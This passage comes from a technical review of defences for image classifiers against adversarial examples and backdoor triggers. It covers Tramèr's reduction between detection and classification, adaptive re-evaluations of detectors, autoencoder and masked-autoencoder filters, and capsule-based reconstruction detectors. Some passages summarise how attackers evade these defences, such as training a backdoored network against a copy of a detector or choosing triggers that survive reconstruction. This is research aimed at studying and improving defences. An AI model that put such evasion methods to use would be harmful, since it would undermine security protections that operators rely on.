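This also affects what a defender can learn from the residual, which is the input minus the reconstruction. Suppose the network enlarges the perturbation in one image from 4.3 to 5.8 without changing its direction. The residual along that direction is then 4.3 − 5.8 = −1.5, about a third as large as the perturbation and opposite in sign. Carlini and Wagner saw something like this in their pictures, where faint lines in the attacked images became more pronounced after reconstruction. Subtracting the reconstruction from the attacked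 image would give a negative of those lines.

A detector might still notice such a residual, since the attacker in this test did not try to keep it small. The result is therefore stronger evidence against purification, and against using the residual to show what the perturbation looks like, than against a detector that only measures the residual's size.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

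Many researchers turned to detection because it looked easier than labelling attacked inputs correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that withstands perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations half as large.

Tramèr treats a detector and its classifier as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. This system is robust at distance ε around a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. A system that rejects everything is therefore not robust, because it rejects x. A robust classifier cannot reject, so it must correctly label every image within its distance.

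Given a system that is robust at distance ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 then covers x itself, which the system accepts, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of the attacked image, and so within ε of x. The system accepts images that close to x only if it labels them correctly, so the returned label must be correct.

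The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes. If a sender sends each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is invalid, but can repair only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2.

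Neither construction is practical in general, because the search covers a region with thousands of dimensions and nobody knows how to search it exhaustively for a neural network. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. The best robust classifiers come from adversarial training, which uses attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this can already achieve perfect accuracy on attacked versions of the training images, but accuracy on new attacked images remains much lower, and more computing power would not obviously close this gap. A claim of robust detection should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at half the distance.

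Tramèr used this as a plausibility check on 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.45, where the best classifier achieved 30%. Another evaluation, on MNIST, allowed perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker could often replace the digit within that limit, so a high detection rate could only mean that the attack was weak.

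MagNet was not one of the 14, but the same check can be applied to it. On CIFAR-10, it had 86.8% accuracy on clean images and 99.9% against BIM with ε = 0.025. The two error rates add up to 13.3%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 86.7%. If this held for every perturbation of that size, a classifier could reach 86.7% accuracy against perturbations half as large, 0.0125 or about 3.2/255. The classifiers in Tramèr's comparison, which are years newer than MagNet, achieved 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. MagNet's result would have been a record for robust classification, which is good reason to suspect that it held only for the attacks tested.

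### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection, and a factor of two is useful. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, closely match the prediction. One certified classifier guarantees 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector guarantees 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

The proof also requires a true distance, in which two steps of length ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Measuring a patch by the area of the smallest square that covers it breaks this rule, because two small patches in opposite corners can only be covered by a square the size of the whole image. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to stickers or to BadNets triggers. A backdoor attacker also has to commit to a trigger in advance, while Tramèr's detector must withstand every possible change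 within a given distance, so a detector could be very good at catching triggers without implying any breakthrough in classification.

In *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) later applied Tramèr's argument to show that combining rejection with transduction reduces the amount of training data needed for robust learning against bounded perturbations. In transduction, the defender sees the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a model.

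Researchers don't yet fully know whether extra computing power can help a defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who may submit any input, without a limit on distance, and defenders with limited computing power, so Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all sufficiently small attackers or a single attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders, where "sufficiently small" means having at most roughly the square root of the other side's resources. The second possibility generalises the attack on MagNet, which succeeded without access to the particular model in use. The theorem doesn't establish which possibility holds for photographs.

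For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, Gluch and colleagues construct an example in which the defender provably benefits from extra computation after seeing the input, given certain cryptographic assumptions. The task is artificial, though, and they cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues in which none of the image defences that did extra computation on each input improved on a fixed classifier.

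### How researchers test detectors now

Other defences failed too. Months before Meng and Chen presented MagNet, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten earlier detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial images were not intrinsic to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen newer defences they re-examined. They add that some of the underlying techniques may have merit, but that only a strong adaptive evaluation can show it.

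In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to assume that the attacker knows the whole design, and to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. They call resisting an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". Ordinary testing cannot replace a deliberate attack, because it measures average behaviour. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. The guidelines also require attackers to stay within the conditions that the defender specified. Carlini and Wagner did this when they tested MagNet, by treating its parameters as secret.

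Detectors are especially easy to overrate. An attack must fool the classifier and the detector together, and a poorly balanced attack can use most of its perturbation on one and fail against the other, which makes the detector look stronger than it is. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, improved this balance and retested four published detectors, including one that looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. In the original evaluations, attacks succeeded at most 2% to 13% of the time. With the same limit on the perturbation, the improved attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time, and with the more common limit of 8/255 they always succeeded.

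An attack counted as successful only if it produced the chosen label and escaped a detector with a 5% false positive rate. This criterion avoids the weaknesses of both AUROC and MagNet's combined accuracy.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) shows current practice. The researchers attack each detector through its own score, check that every perturbation stays within its limit, and report how often the attack fools the classifier and how often it gets past the detector. Their own detector is a second network, the verifier, which flags an input if it gives the classifier's label a low probability. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on the classifier that each detector missed, at a false positive rate of about 5%. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 larger photographs in ten classes.

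| Dataset | Four older detectors, L-infinity attack | Verifier, L-infinity attack | Verifier, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100 | 57 | 96 |
| SVHN | 97–99 | 57 | 95 |
| STL-10 | 100 | 51 | 38 |

The verifier's results against L-infinity attacks are modest enough to be believable. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 30% after counting the verifier's missed attacks and false alarms and the classifier's ordinary errors. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies that a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, which is far below the 79% that researchers had already achieved.

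The improvement comes from training the verifier on attacks designed to fool it. Without this training, 99.8% of attacks got through. The L2 results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN suggest that MagNet's designers had reason to avoid training on attacks, because the verifier was trained only on L-infinity attacks and missed nearly all the L2 ones.

Few defences have held up under adaptive testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists as exceptions adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over many noisy copies of the input. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and doesn't carry over well to other kinds of attack. Smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee, but it usually doesn't cover all the perturbations that are too small for a person to notice.

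## Autoencoders as filters against backdoor triggers

The attackers who defeated MagNet could compute a new perturbation for every image, but a backdoor attacker is limited to triggers that the classifier learned during training. If an autoencoder damages those triggers enough, the attacker can't simply look for another. Purification might therefore work better against backdoors than it did against adversarial perturbations.

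In *Neural Trojans* (2017), published the same year as MagNet, Liu, Xie and Srivastava tested an autoencoder as a filter against backdoors, also called trojans. They consider a company that buys a trained digit classifier it can't inspect or change, so it puts an autoencoder in front of the classifier.

The triggers in this test were whole images. Acting as a malicious seller, Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on 60,000 handwritten MNIST digits and 864 images of the digit 4 in printed computer fonts. They gave all the printed 4s the same label and built ten such classifiers, one for each possible label. Without a defence, the classifiers gave printed 4s the seller's chosen label 99.2% of the time.

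The autoencoder had trained only on handwritten digits, so it distorted the printed ones, sometimes so badly that a person couldn't read them. It disabled 90.2% of the triggers. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 2.36 percentage points on average, to 95.4%. For a classifier with no backdoor, it fell by one point.

The 90.2% figure understates how well the autoencoder worked. The seller chose a different target label for each of the ten classifiers, so any label given to a printed 4 is the target for exactly one of them. Ten harmless classifiers that agreed with each other would therefore output the seller's chosen label 10% of the time by coincidence, and the measured rate was 9.8%. With the autoencoder in place, the backdoored classifiers also gave printed 4s the same label as the clean classifier in 96.8% of cases.

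The test was easy, though, because every part of a printed 4 differs a little from handwriting. A BadNets image is an ordinary picture with a few changed pixels, so the autoencoder must reproduce everything except those pixels.

Liu and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't use reconstruction. It has ten decision trees, each trained to recognise one digit, and it rejects any input that none of them recognises. It caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also rejected 12.2% of the handwritten digits. The autoencoder affected honest users much less, but a distorted printed 4 still gets a label, so the company never learns that someone tried to use the backdoor.

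### Why photographs are harder

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested an autoencoder against small triggers whose pattern and position change from image to image. A second network, trained together with the classifier, generates the triggers. On MNIST, the autoencoder stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate only from about 100% to about 75%, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.8%. Salem and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the amount of detail in photographs. They suggest rejecting inputs that lie too far from their reconstructions, as MagNet's error detector already did.

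An autoencoder can also remove too much. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, studied classifiers trained on distilled data, where a service compresses tens of thousands of training images into, say, 100 synthetic ones. A malicious service can build a trigger into those images. In one test on CIFAR-10, a denoising autoencoder cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.4%. In another, on STL-10, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 28.3% and every trigger still worked. Training the autoencoder on images that contained the trigger didn't help. On the same CIFAR-10 test, it left 14.5% of triggers working and reduced accuracy to 19.1%, when guessing would give 10%. Classifiers trained on 100 images are probably fragile, so these losses may be larger than usual.

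The trade-off shows up most clearly when only the autoencoder changes. Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, compared four designs on CIFAR-10, with small patches as triggers:

| Autoencoder | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Triggers still working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| More complex | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| More complex again | 7.7 | 2.5 |
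| With skip connections | 0.3 | 100.0 |

Skip connections carry detail from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the compressed code. They gave the best reconstructions but no protection, so a defender who judges an autoencoder only by how well it reproduces clean images would choose a design that doesn't stop the attack. The simplest design blurred images so much that the classifier made many ordinary mistakes, and some of the 6% are probably mistakes that happened to match the attacker's label.

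### Which triggers survive reconstruction

Do and colleagues also trained a plain autoencoder of the *Neural Trojans* kind and tested it against five types of trigger:

- **Patches:** one of 20 small squares of random pixels, each with its own fixed position.
- **Noise blends:** a full-size image of random noise, mixed into the picture at 10% strength.
- **Photo blends:** the same, but with a real image in place of the noise. Colourful, repetitive images, such as a pile of sweets, worked best.
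- **Input-specific patterns:** a different pattern for each picture, generated by a network.
- **Warps:** the slight bending of the whole image used in WaNet.

Without a defence, nearly all of these triggers worked. The table shows the percentage that still worked after reconstruction. GTSRB contains photographs of road signs, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
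|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise blend | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Photo blend | 1.8 | 35.9 | 52.6 | 73.6 |
| Input-specific | 1.1 | 20.5 | 2.1 | 15.1 |
| Warp | 1.7 | 34.9 | 62.3 | 76.5 |

(The CelebA classifier is only 79% accurate, so some of the figures in that column are ordinary errors.)

The likely explanation is that an autoencoder removes patterns its compressed code cannot represent efficiently. Random pixels change abruptly from one to the next, and a code learned from photographs can capture little of that variation. A faint second photograph consists of smooth colours and shapes, which the autoencoder routinely reproduces. A warped photograph is still a plausible photograph, so the perturbation keeps it within the range of natural images. Handwritten digits vary so little that an autoencoder trained on them can reproduce hardly anything else,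 which would explain why it removed all five triggers on MNIST.

Warps and photo blends that the autoencoder copies are also largely missing from the residual.

### Making detail expensive

Do and colleagues improved the plain autoencoder by changing what it trains for. Let F(x) be the filtered image, y the correct label, and z the autoencoder's internal code. Their variational filter minimises

L(x, y) = −log p(y | F(x)) + λ₁ ‖F(x) − x‖ + λ₂ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

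The first term is low when the suspect classifier gives the filtered image its correct label. The second is the reconstruction error, which is all a plain autoencoder minimises. The third penalises information in the code. For each entry of the code, a variational encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, q(z|x), instead of a single number, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far this distribution is from p(z), a standard bell curve that is the same for every image.

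If the encoder always returned the standard bell curve, the code would contain no information about the image and the decoder could only produce a generic picture. Training penalizes each departure from that curve. For an entry with the standard spread and mean μ, the penalty is μ²/2 nats, so a mean of 1 adds half a nat and a mean of 3 adds 4.5. Training therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the reconstruction or classification of clean images by more than the penalty it adds. Clean images contain no triggers, so learning to encode triggers would bring no such improvement.

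If the weight λ₂ is too low, triggers get through the filter, and if it is too high, the filter degrades the image. Do and colleagues chose 0.003 by checking how often the classifier labelled triggered images correctly after filtering. A real defender has no triggered images, so they couldn't make that check.

Their adversarial filter drops the price on information and trains against invented triggers instead:

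1. A generator network takes random noise and a class, and produces a trigger, which consists of a pattern and a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel.
2. The defender blends this trigger into a clean image.
3. The generator trains to make the classifier output the chosen class both before and after filtering, while keeping the mask small.
4. The filter trains to turn the triggered image back into the clean one, with its correct label.

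The two networks are trained alternately. Early versions of the generator tended to succeed by making ever larger triggers, so Do and colleagues put a hard limit on the size of the mask.

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10, again as the percentage of triggers that still worked. The column "classifier term only" gives the results for an autoencoder trained with the first two terms of the loss.

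| Trigger | Classifier term only | Variational filter | Adversarial filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Noise blend | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Photo blend | 37.5 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Input-specific | 16.4 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Warp | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Clean accuracy lost (points) | 3.2–4.8 | 6.4–8.0 | 4.3–5.6 |

The classifier term alone cut the success rate of warp triggers from 34.9% to 4.8%. Do and colleagues explain that this term keeps the filtered image from activating the backdoor even when it looks very similar to the original. A filter can thus disable a trigger without removing it. With patches, too, the filters mostly blurred the trigger, which was enough to disable it. This helps purification but makes the trigger harder to recover from the residual, which would then contain only the difference between a sharp patch and a blurred one.

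The adversarial filter did best against warping triggers, although it was trained only on blended patterns. Do and colleagues chose blending because, with a suitable mask and pattern, it can turn any image into any other. MagNet was designed to avoid training on attacks because earlier detectors had failed on unfamiliar ones, but this filter's training did carry over to warps.

These gains require more access than *Neural Trojans* assumed. To train with the classifier term, the defender needs the classifier's gradients and labelled clean images (7,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments). With only 350 images and the same number of training steps, the variational filter still blocked most input-specific triggers, letting through 4.7% instead of 3.1%, but the loss of clean accuracy rose from 7.7 to 11.3 points.

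In all the tests above, every trigger led to the same class. Do and colleagues also trained backdoors that moved each input to the next class, so that a triggered 3 in MNIST became a 4. The filters did much worse on this MNIST test than on the others, with the variational filter leaving 49.7% of patch triggers working and the adversarial filter 19.3%. The same change made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, so simple images are evidently not always easier to filter.

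### From filter to detector

To avoid losing accuracy on clean images, Do and colleagues run the classifier on both the original and the filtered image. They return the label if the two results agree and reject the input otherwise. This resembles MagNet's divergence detectors, but it compares only the final labels and has no threshold to set.

With the adversarial filter on CIFAR-10, this detector missed between 0.9% and 5.9% of triggered images, depending on the trigger, and flagged 8% to 9% of clean ones. With the variational filter, it missed 1.3% to 10.9% and flagged about 11% of clean ones. The false positive rate depends heavily on the classifier's task. With the adversarial filter, it was below 1% on road signs and between 16% and 21% on faces. The detector has no threshold to adjust, so a defender who finds 9% too high has to train a different filter. Do and colleagues measured the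 false positive rates on ordinary clean images, and benign noise could raise them if filtering changes the labels of grainy pictures more often than those of clean ones.

When the trigger is large, detecting and rejecting the image has a clear advantage over filtering it. Do and colleagues enlarged the patch to 23 by 23 pixels, which covers about half of a CIFAR-10 image. The variational filter still disabled the trigger in 92.8% of cases, but the classifier's accuracy on the filtered images was 78 percentage points lower than on clean images because the patch had covered much of the object. The detector flagged 93.2% of the images with this patch, at a false positive rate of 14.1%.

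### Finding the trigger by hiding parts of the image

All these filters reconstruct the whole image, which degrades the clean parts along with the trigger. Sun, Pang and colleagues (*Mask and Restore*, 2023) try to find the trigger first and replace only that region. Their defence, BDMAE, uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The autoencoder is pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the defender needs no clean data for the task. The only information BDMAE needs from the classifier is its output labels.

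The network divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 squares and can restore a recognisable picture with three quarters of them hidden. BDMAE then works as follows:

1. It hides a random 75% of the squares, restores them and records the classifier's label. It does this 25 times with different squares hidden.
2. It gives each square an image score, which is high if the restored square looks different from the original. The comparison uses structural similarity, a measure of whether two small regions match in brightness, contrast and pattern.
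3. It gives each square a label score, which is the share of the 25 trials in which the square was hidden and the label changed.
4. It refines both scores in ten rounds. In each round, it hides a group of suspicious squares, favouring neighbours. If the label changes, their scores go up and those of the other suspects go down. If not, the reverse happens.
5. It averages the two scores, restores the squares with the highest averages and classifies the result.

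The refinement is necessary because the first label scores barely separate the trigger from its surroundings. Suppose the trigger fits in one square and the label changes exactly when that square is hidden, which happens in about 19 of 25 trials. The trigger's square then scores 19/25, or 0.76. But any other square is also hidden in about three quarters of those 19 trials, so it scores about 0.57 even though hiding it doesn't affect the label. In total, BDMAE runs the classifier more than 40 times per image.

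The table gives accuracy in per cent for the larger of two versions. The triggers were small patches and, on the larger images, icons.

| Dataset | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, BDMAE | Triggered images, no defence | Triggered images, BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 0.9 | 91.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.5 | 98.4 | 1.4 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5 | 83.9 | 9.7 | 83.7 |
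| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0 | 72.6 | 0.5 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3 | 69.5 | 0.2 | 73.9 |

On CIFAR-10 and road signs, BDMAE restores almost all the accuracy lost to the trigger, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. None of the whole-image filters did as well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the loss on clean images is large. With 100 classes, clean accuracy fell by nearly 13 points, although Sun and colleagues write that the defence doesn't compromise clean images. It fell by the same amount for classifiers that had no backdoor.

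With 50 or 100 classes, BDMAE even did better on triggered images than on clean ones. A plausible reason is that hiding three quarters of a photograph often changes the classifier's prediction, whether or not there is a trigger. The scores concentrate on the trigger if there is one, but in a clean image they may concentrate on the animal or object pictured, and BDMAE then paints over what the classifier needs to identify the image.

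Less compact triggers are harder to find. Attacks using input-specific curves and shapes, often broken into several pieces, still succeeded 10.5% to 13.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21.4% to 27.4% on road signs. Attacks using a faint patch of noise in the corner of ImageNet pictures succeeded 14.3% to 17.3% of the time, but only about 5% when the pictures were simply shrunk and padded back to size instead.

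Sun and colleagues restrict BDMAE to local triggers, as its design requires. It replaces at most a quarter of the squares, on the assumption that a trigger doesn't dominate the image. A warp or a photo blend affects every square, including the visible ones from which the network restores the hidden ones, so the restored squares might well contain the trigger too. For such triggers, Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the whole image first, but that brings back the loss of detail that BDMAE was designed to avoid.

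### Triggers chosen to survive

Like backdoor defences in general, these filters have achieved their best results on small images and visible patches. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet benchmark. Most tests used simple, visible patches, and almost none involved an attacker who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues retested a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse than the original papers had reported.

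A backdoor attacker who expects a filter can prepare for it during training. Salem and colleagues did this against a different defence, MNTD, which trains a set of classifiers to detect backdoored networks. At first, 98% of the classifiers detected their backdoored network. The researchers then trained their own copy of the detector on separate data and made a low score from this copy an additional training objective for the backdoored network. After that, one of 50 classifiers detected the backdoor, and any drop in the attack's success rate or the clean accuracy was below 1%.

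A similar method should work against an autoencoder. The attacker would train one on similar images and penalise triggers that it fails to reproduce. MagNet's history suggests a trigger that survives the attacker's autoencoder would often survive the defender's too. The photo blends and warps got through the plain autoencoder without being tuned in this way.

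## Reconstruction from the class the network predicts

MagNet's autoencoders don't use the classifier's label, so they can copy a well-chosen perturbation into the reconstruction. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) instead used a network that reconstructs each image as an example of the class it has just predicted. If a perturbation makes the network classify a cat as a dog, the detector compares the cat with a reconstructed dog, and the two should differ a lot even if the perturbation was tiny. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) developed the method further and tested it much more thoroughly in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*.

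### Capsules and masking

The method grew out of capsule networks. A capsule is a group of units that together output a vector, whereas a unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. In the version that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017, the last layer has one capsule per class, and each capsule outputs 16 numbers. The magnitude of the vector gives the probability that the class is present. The numbers, called pose parameters, describe the particular example, such as how a digit leans.

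That design already included a small network that turns the pose parameters back into a picture. Its purpose was to improve classification by making the capsules retain more information about the image. Frosst and colleagues turned it into a detector:

1. The capsule network classifies the input. The class with the longest vector wins.
2. A mask sets the pose parameters of every other class to zero.
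3. The reconstruction network draws an image from what remains. For a digit, it has 16 numbers from which to draw 784 pixels.
4. The detector computes the L2 distance between the input and this image.
5. It flags the input if the distance is above the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images.

The last step fixes the false positive rate at 5%, compared with 0.1% for each of MagNet's detectors on digits. As with MagNet, training and setting the threshold require no attacked images.

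To see why the label should help, let A_c(x) be the reconstruction of x from the capsule for class c. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the label from the correct class y to the class t. Adding and subtracting A_y(x) splits the residual into three parts:

r(x + δ) = [x − A_y(x)] + δ + [A_y(x) − A_t(x + δ)]

The first part is the usual error on a clean image, and the second is the perturbation. The third is the reconstructed cat minus the reconstructed dog, which can be large even when δ is very small. If benign noise doesn't change the label, the third part should be small, so in principle the method could distinguish an attack from noise of the same size. However, the residual no longer approximates the perturbation, because most of it may be the difference between the two reconstructions.

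Real reconstructions don't always look like the predicted class. When Frosst and colleagues attacked images of a 6 and a 9 to make the network output "1", the reconstructions looked more like a 1 than the inputs did. But a follow-up paper, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), found that reconstructions of attacked images were often blurry or still close to the original. In one example, the attack changed the network's label for a 4 to "3", but the network labelled the reconstruction "4".

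### Three models for comparison

To find out how much the predicted class contributes, Qin and colleagues compared three models with equal numbers of parameters and similar accuracy on clean images:

- **CapsNet** is the capsule network with masking, as described above.
- **CNN+CR** is an ordinary convolutional network whose last hidden layer has one group of units per class. The sum of a group's outputs is that class's logit, and the same masking keeps only the winning group for reconstruction.
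- **CNN+R** reconstructs from the entire last hidden layer, without masking.

The two convolutional networks differ only in the masking, which ties the reconstruction to the predicted class and cuts the information available for reconstruction from 160 numbers to 16. Using fewer numbers would make perturbations harder to copy even if those numbers had nothing to do with class, so a better result for CNN+CR doesn't prove that the predicted class is responsible.

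### The undetected rate

Researchers often report the detection rate, the share of attacked images that a detector flags. Qin and colleagues object that a detector doesn't need to flag attacks that fail to change the label. Suppose an attacker submits 100 images and only ten fool the classifier. A detector that flags only those ten stops every harmful image but has a detection rate of 10%, while one that flags only the 90 failed attacks has a rate of 90%.

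They therefore use the undetected rate, the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. In the example, this rate is 0% for the first detector and 10% for the second.

The undetected rate depends on both the classifier and the detector, so it can be low even with a poor detector if the classifier is hard to fool. Judging the detector therefore also requires the attack's success rate. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, one FGSM attack fooled CapsNet 22% of the time and did so undetected 20% of the time, which means the detector missed ten of every eleven successful attacks.

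### Results against ordinary attacks

In the next table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of attacks that fooled the classifier, and the second is the undetected rate. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Targeted attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, while untargeted attacks could produce any wrong label. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not try to evade the detector.

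| Dataset and attack | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, targeted | 86 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 99 / 2 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 47 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 100 / 19 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD, targeted | 55 / 10 | 89 / 28 | 98 / 19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD, untargeted | 87 / 51 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 34 |
| SVHN, PGD, targeted | 84 / 46 | 99 / 90 | 100 / 86 |
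| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 100 / 94 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 |

PGD fooled CapsNet on 86% of digits and never evaded the detector. This is only weak evidence that using the predicted class helps detection, because CNN+R, which reconstructs without it, also caught every PGD attack on MNIST. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 8.4. A residual that large is easy to detect whether or not the reconstruction uses the predicted class.

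The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the L2 norm of the perturbation small, so detection depends more on the difference between the two reconstructions. For untargeted attacks, masking cut the convolutional network's undetected rate from 63% to 28%, and using capsules lowered it to 19%.

On Fashion-MNIST, the ranking of the models depends on the attack. CapsNet has the lowest undetected rate for targeted PGD, mainly because fewer attacks fool it. Among the attacks that succeed, CapsNet and CNN+R each miss just under a fifth. For untargeted PGD, CapsNet has the highest undetected rate of the three models. On SVHN, the Carlini–Wagner attack gets past every model at least 90% of the time. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the L2 distance, which becomes a poorer measure of visual similarity as images get larger and gain colour.

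It is uncertain how much the capsules contribute. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) examined the components of capsule networks and concluded that class-conditional reconstruction is also useful in other networks, but that it was too early for a solid conclusion about whether capsule networks resist adversarial attacks. The best evidence that masking helps comes from CIFAR-10, where the undetected rate rose when Qin and colleagues removed masking from a capsule network.

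### Naturally corrupted digits

Qin and colleagues also tried 17 kinds of corruption on MNIST, such as blur, fog and stray lines, which hardly affect human readers. CapsNet mislabelled 83.7% of the digits with fog and 12.1% with random Gaussian noise, and the detector caught every mistake in both cases. CapsNet mislabelled 10.3% of the blurred digits, and 4.1% of all blurred digits were both mislabelled and undetected, perhaps because the reconstructions are themselves a little blurred. With altered contrast, the undetected rate was 49.4% for CNN+R, 32.6% for CNN+CR and zero for CapsNet.

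Qin and colleagues count these results as successes because they want a detector that flags any departure from the training data. The results are worrying for someone trying to tell attacks from benign noise. CapsNet still labelled 88% of the noisy digits correctly, and the undetected rate doesn't measure how many of those the detector rejected. It probably rejected most of them, because under Gaussian noise CNN+R, without using the predicted class, also caught all its mistakes, which suggests that the size of the residual alone triggered detection.

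### Attacks that take the detector into account

Qin and colleagues then attacked their own system with full knowledge of the detector. The table gives CapsNet's results for PGD, again as success rate and undetected rate.

| Dataset and goal | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker tries to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 86 / 0 | 51 / 34 |
| MNIST, untargeted | 99 / 0 | 88 / 38 |
| Fashion-MNIST, targeted | 55 / 10 | 54 / 30 |
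| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | 87 / 51 | 85 / 76 |
| SVHN, targeted | 84 / 46 | 82 / 79 |
| SVHN, untargeted | 99 / 68 | 99 / 98 |

Evading the detector made targeted attacks on MNIST much less successful at fooling the classifier, with the success rate falling from 86% to 51%. The paper stresses this drop, but the success rate hardly fell on the other two datasets, and nearly every successful attack on SVHN went undetected. CapsNet resisted these attacks better than the convolutional networks, whose undetected rates for targeted attacks on MNIST were 68% and 71%.

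*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021), by other researchers, re-tested the detector with less favourable results. Ordinary untargeted PGD went undetected 33% of the time on MNIST, 51% on Fashion-MNIST and 92% on SVHN, where Qin and colleagues had reported 0%, 51% and 68%. The re-test probably used smaller perturbations, since the paper's usual limit on SVHN is 0.047, less than half of the 0.1 that Qin and colleagues allowed. Smaller perturbations leave smaller residuals, so the original perfect score on MNIST may have depended partly on the size of the attacks. An attack designed for both capsule networks and this detector raised the undetected rates to 67%, 86% and 97%.

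### Do the undetected images stop being adversarial?

Frosst and colleagues responded to such numbers by examining the images that got past the capsule network's detector. Several house numbers altered to be classified as "0" did look like zeros. Qin and colleagues saw the same in a random sample, but rarely with the convolutional networks. The attacks' success also depended on how similar the original and target classes were. On Fashion-MNIST, Frosst and colleagues' attack never turned a shoe into trousers.

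Accepting such an image as a "0" is not a mistake, so some of the undetected rates above may overstate how often detection fails. But at first, only the researchers' own impression of the pictures supported this.

The 2020 follow-up tested whether undetected attacks look like the target digit to people. Qin and colleagues collected labels for 1,500 SVHN images, each from five people who didn't know the purpose of the study. The labelers saw the target digit in 69.7% of the undetected images that the attacker had prepared on a substitute network, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary convolutional network. This difference is hard to explain unless the detector forces the attacker to draw something like the target.

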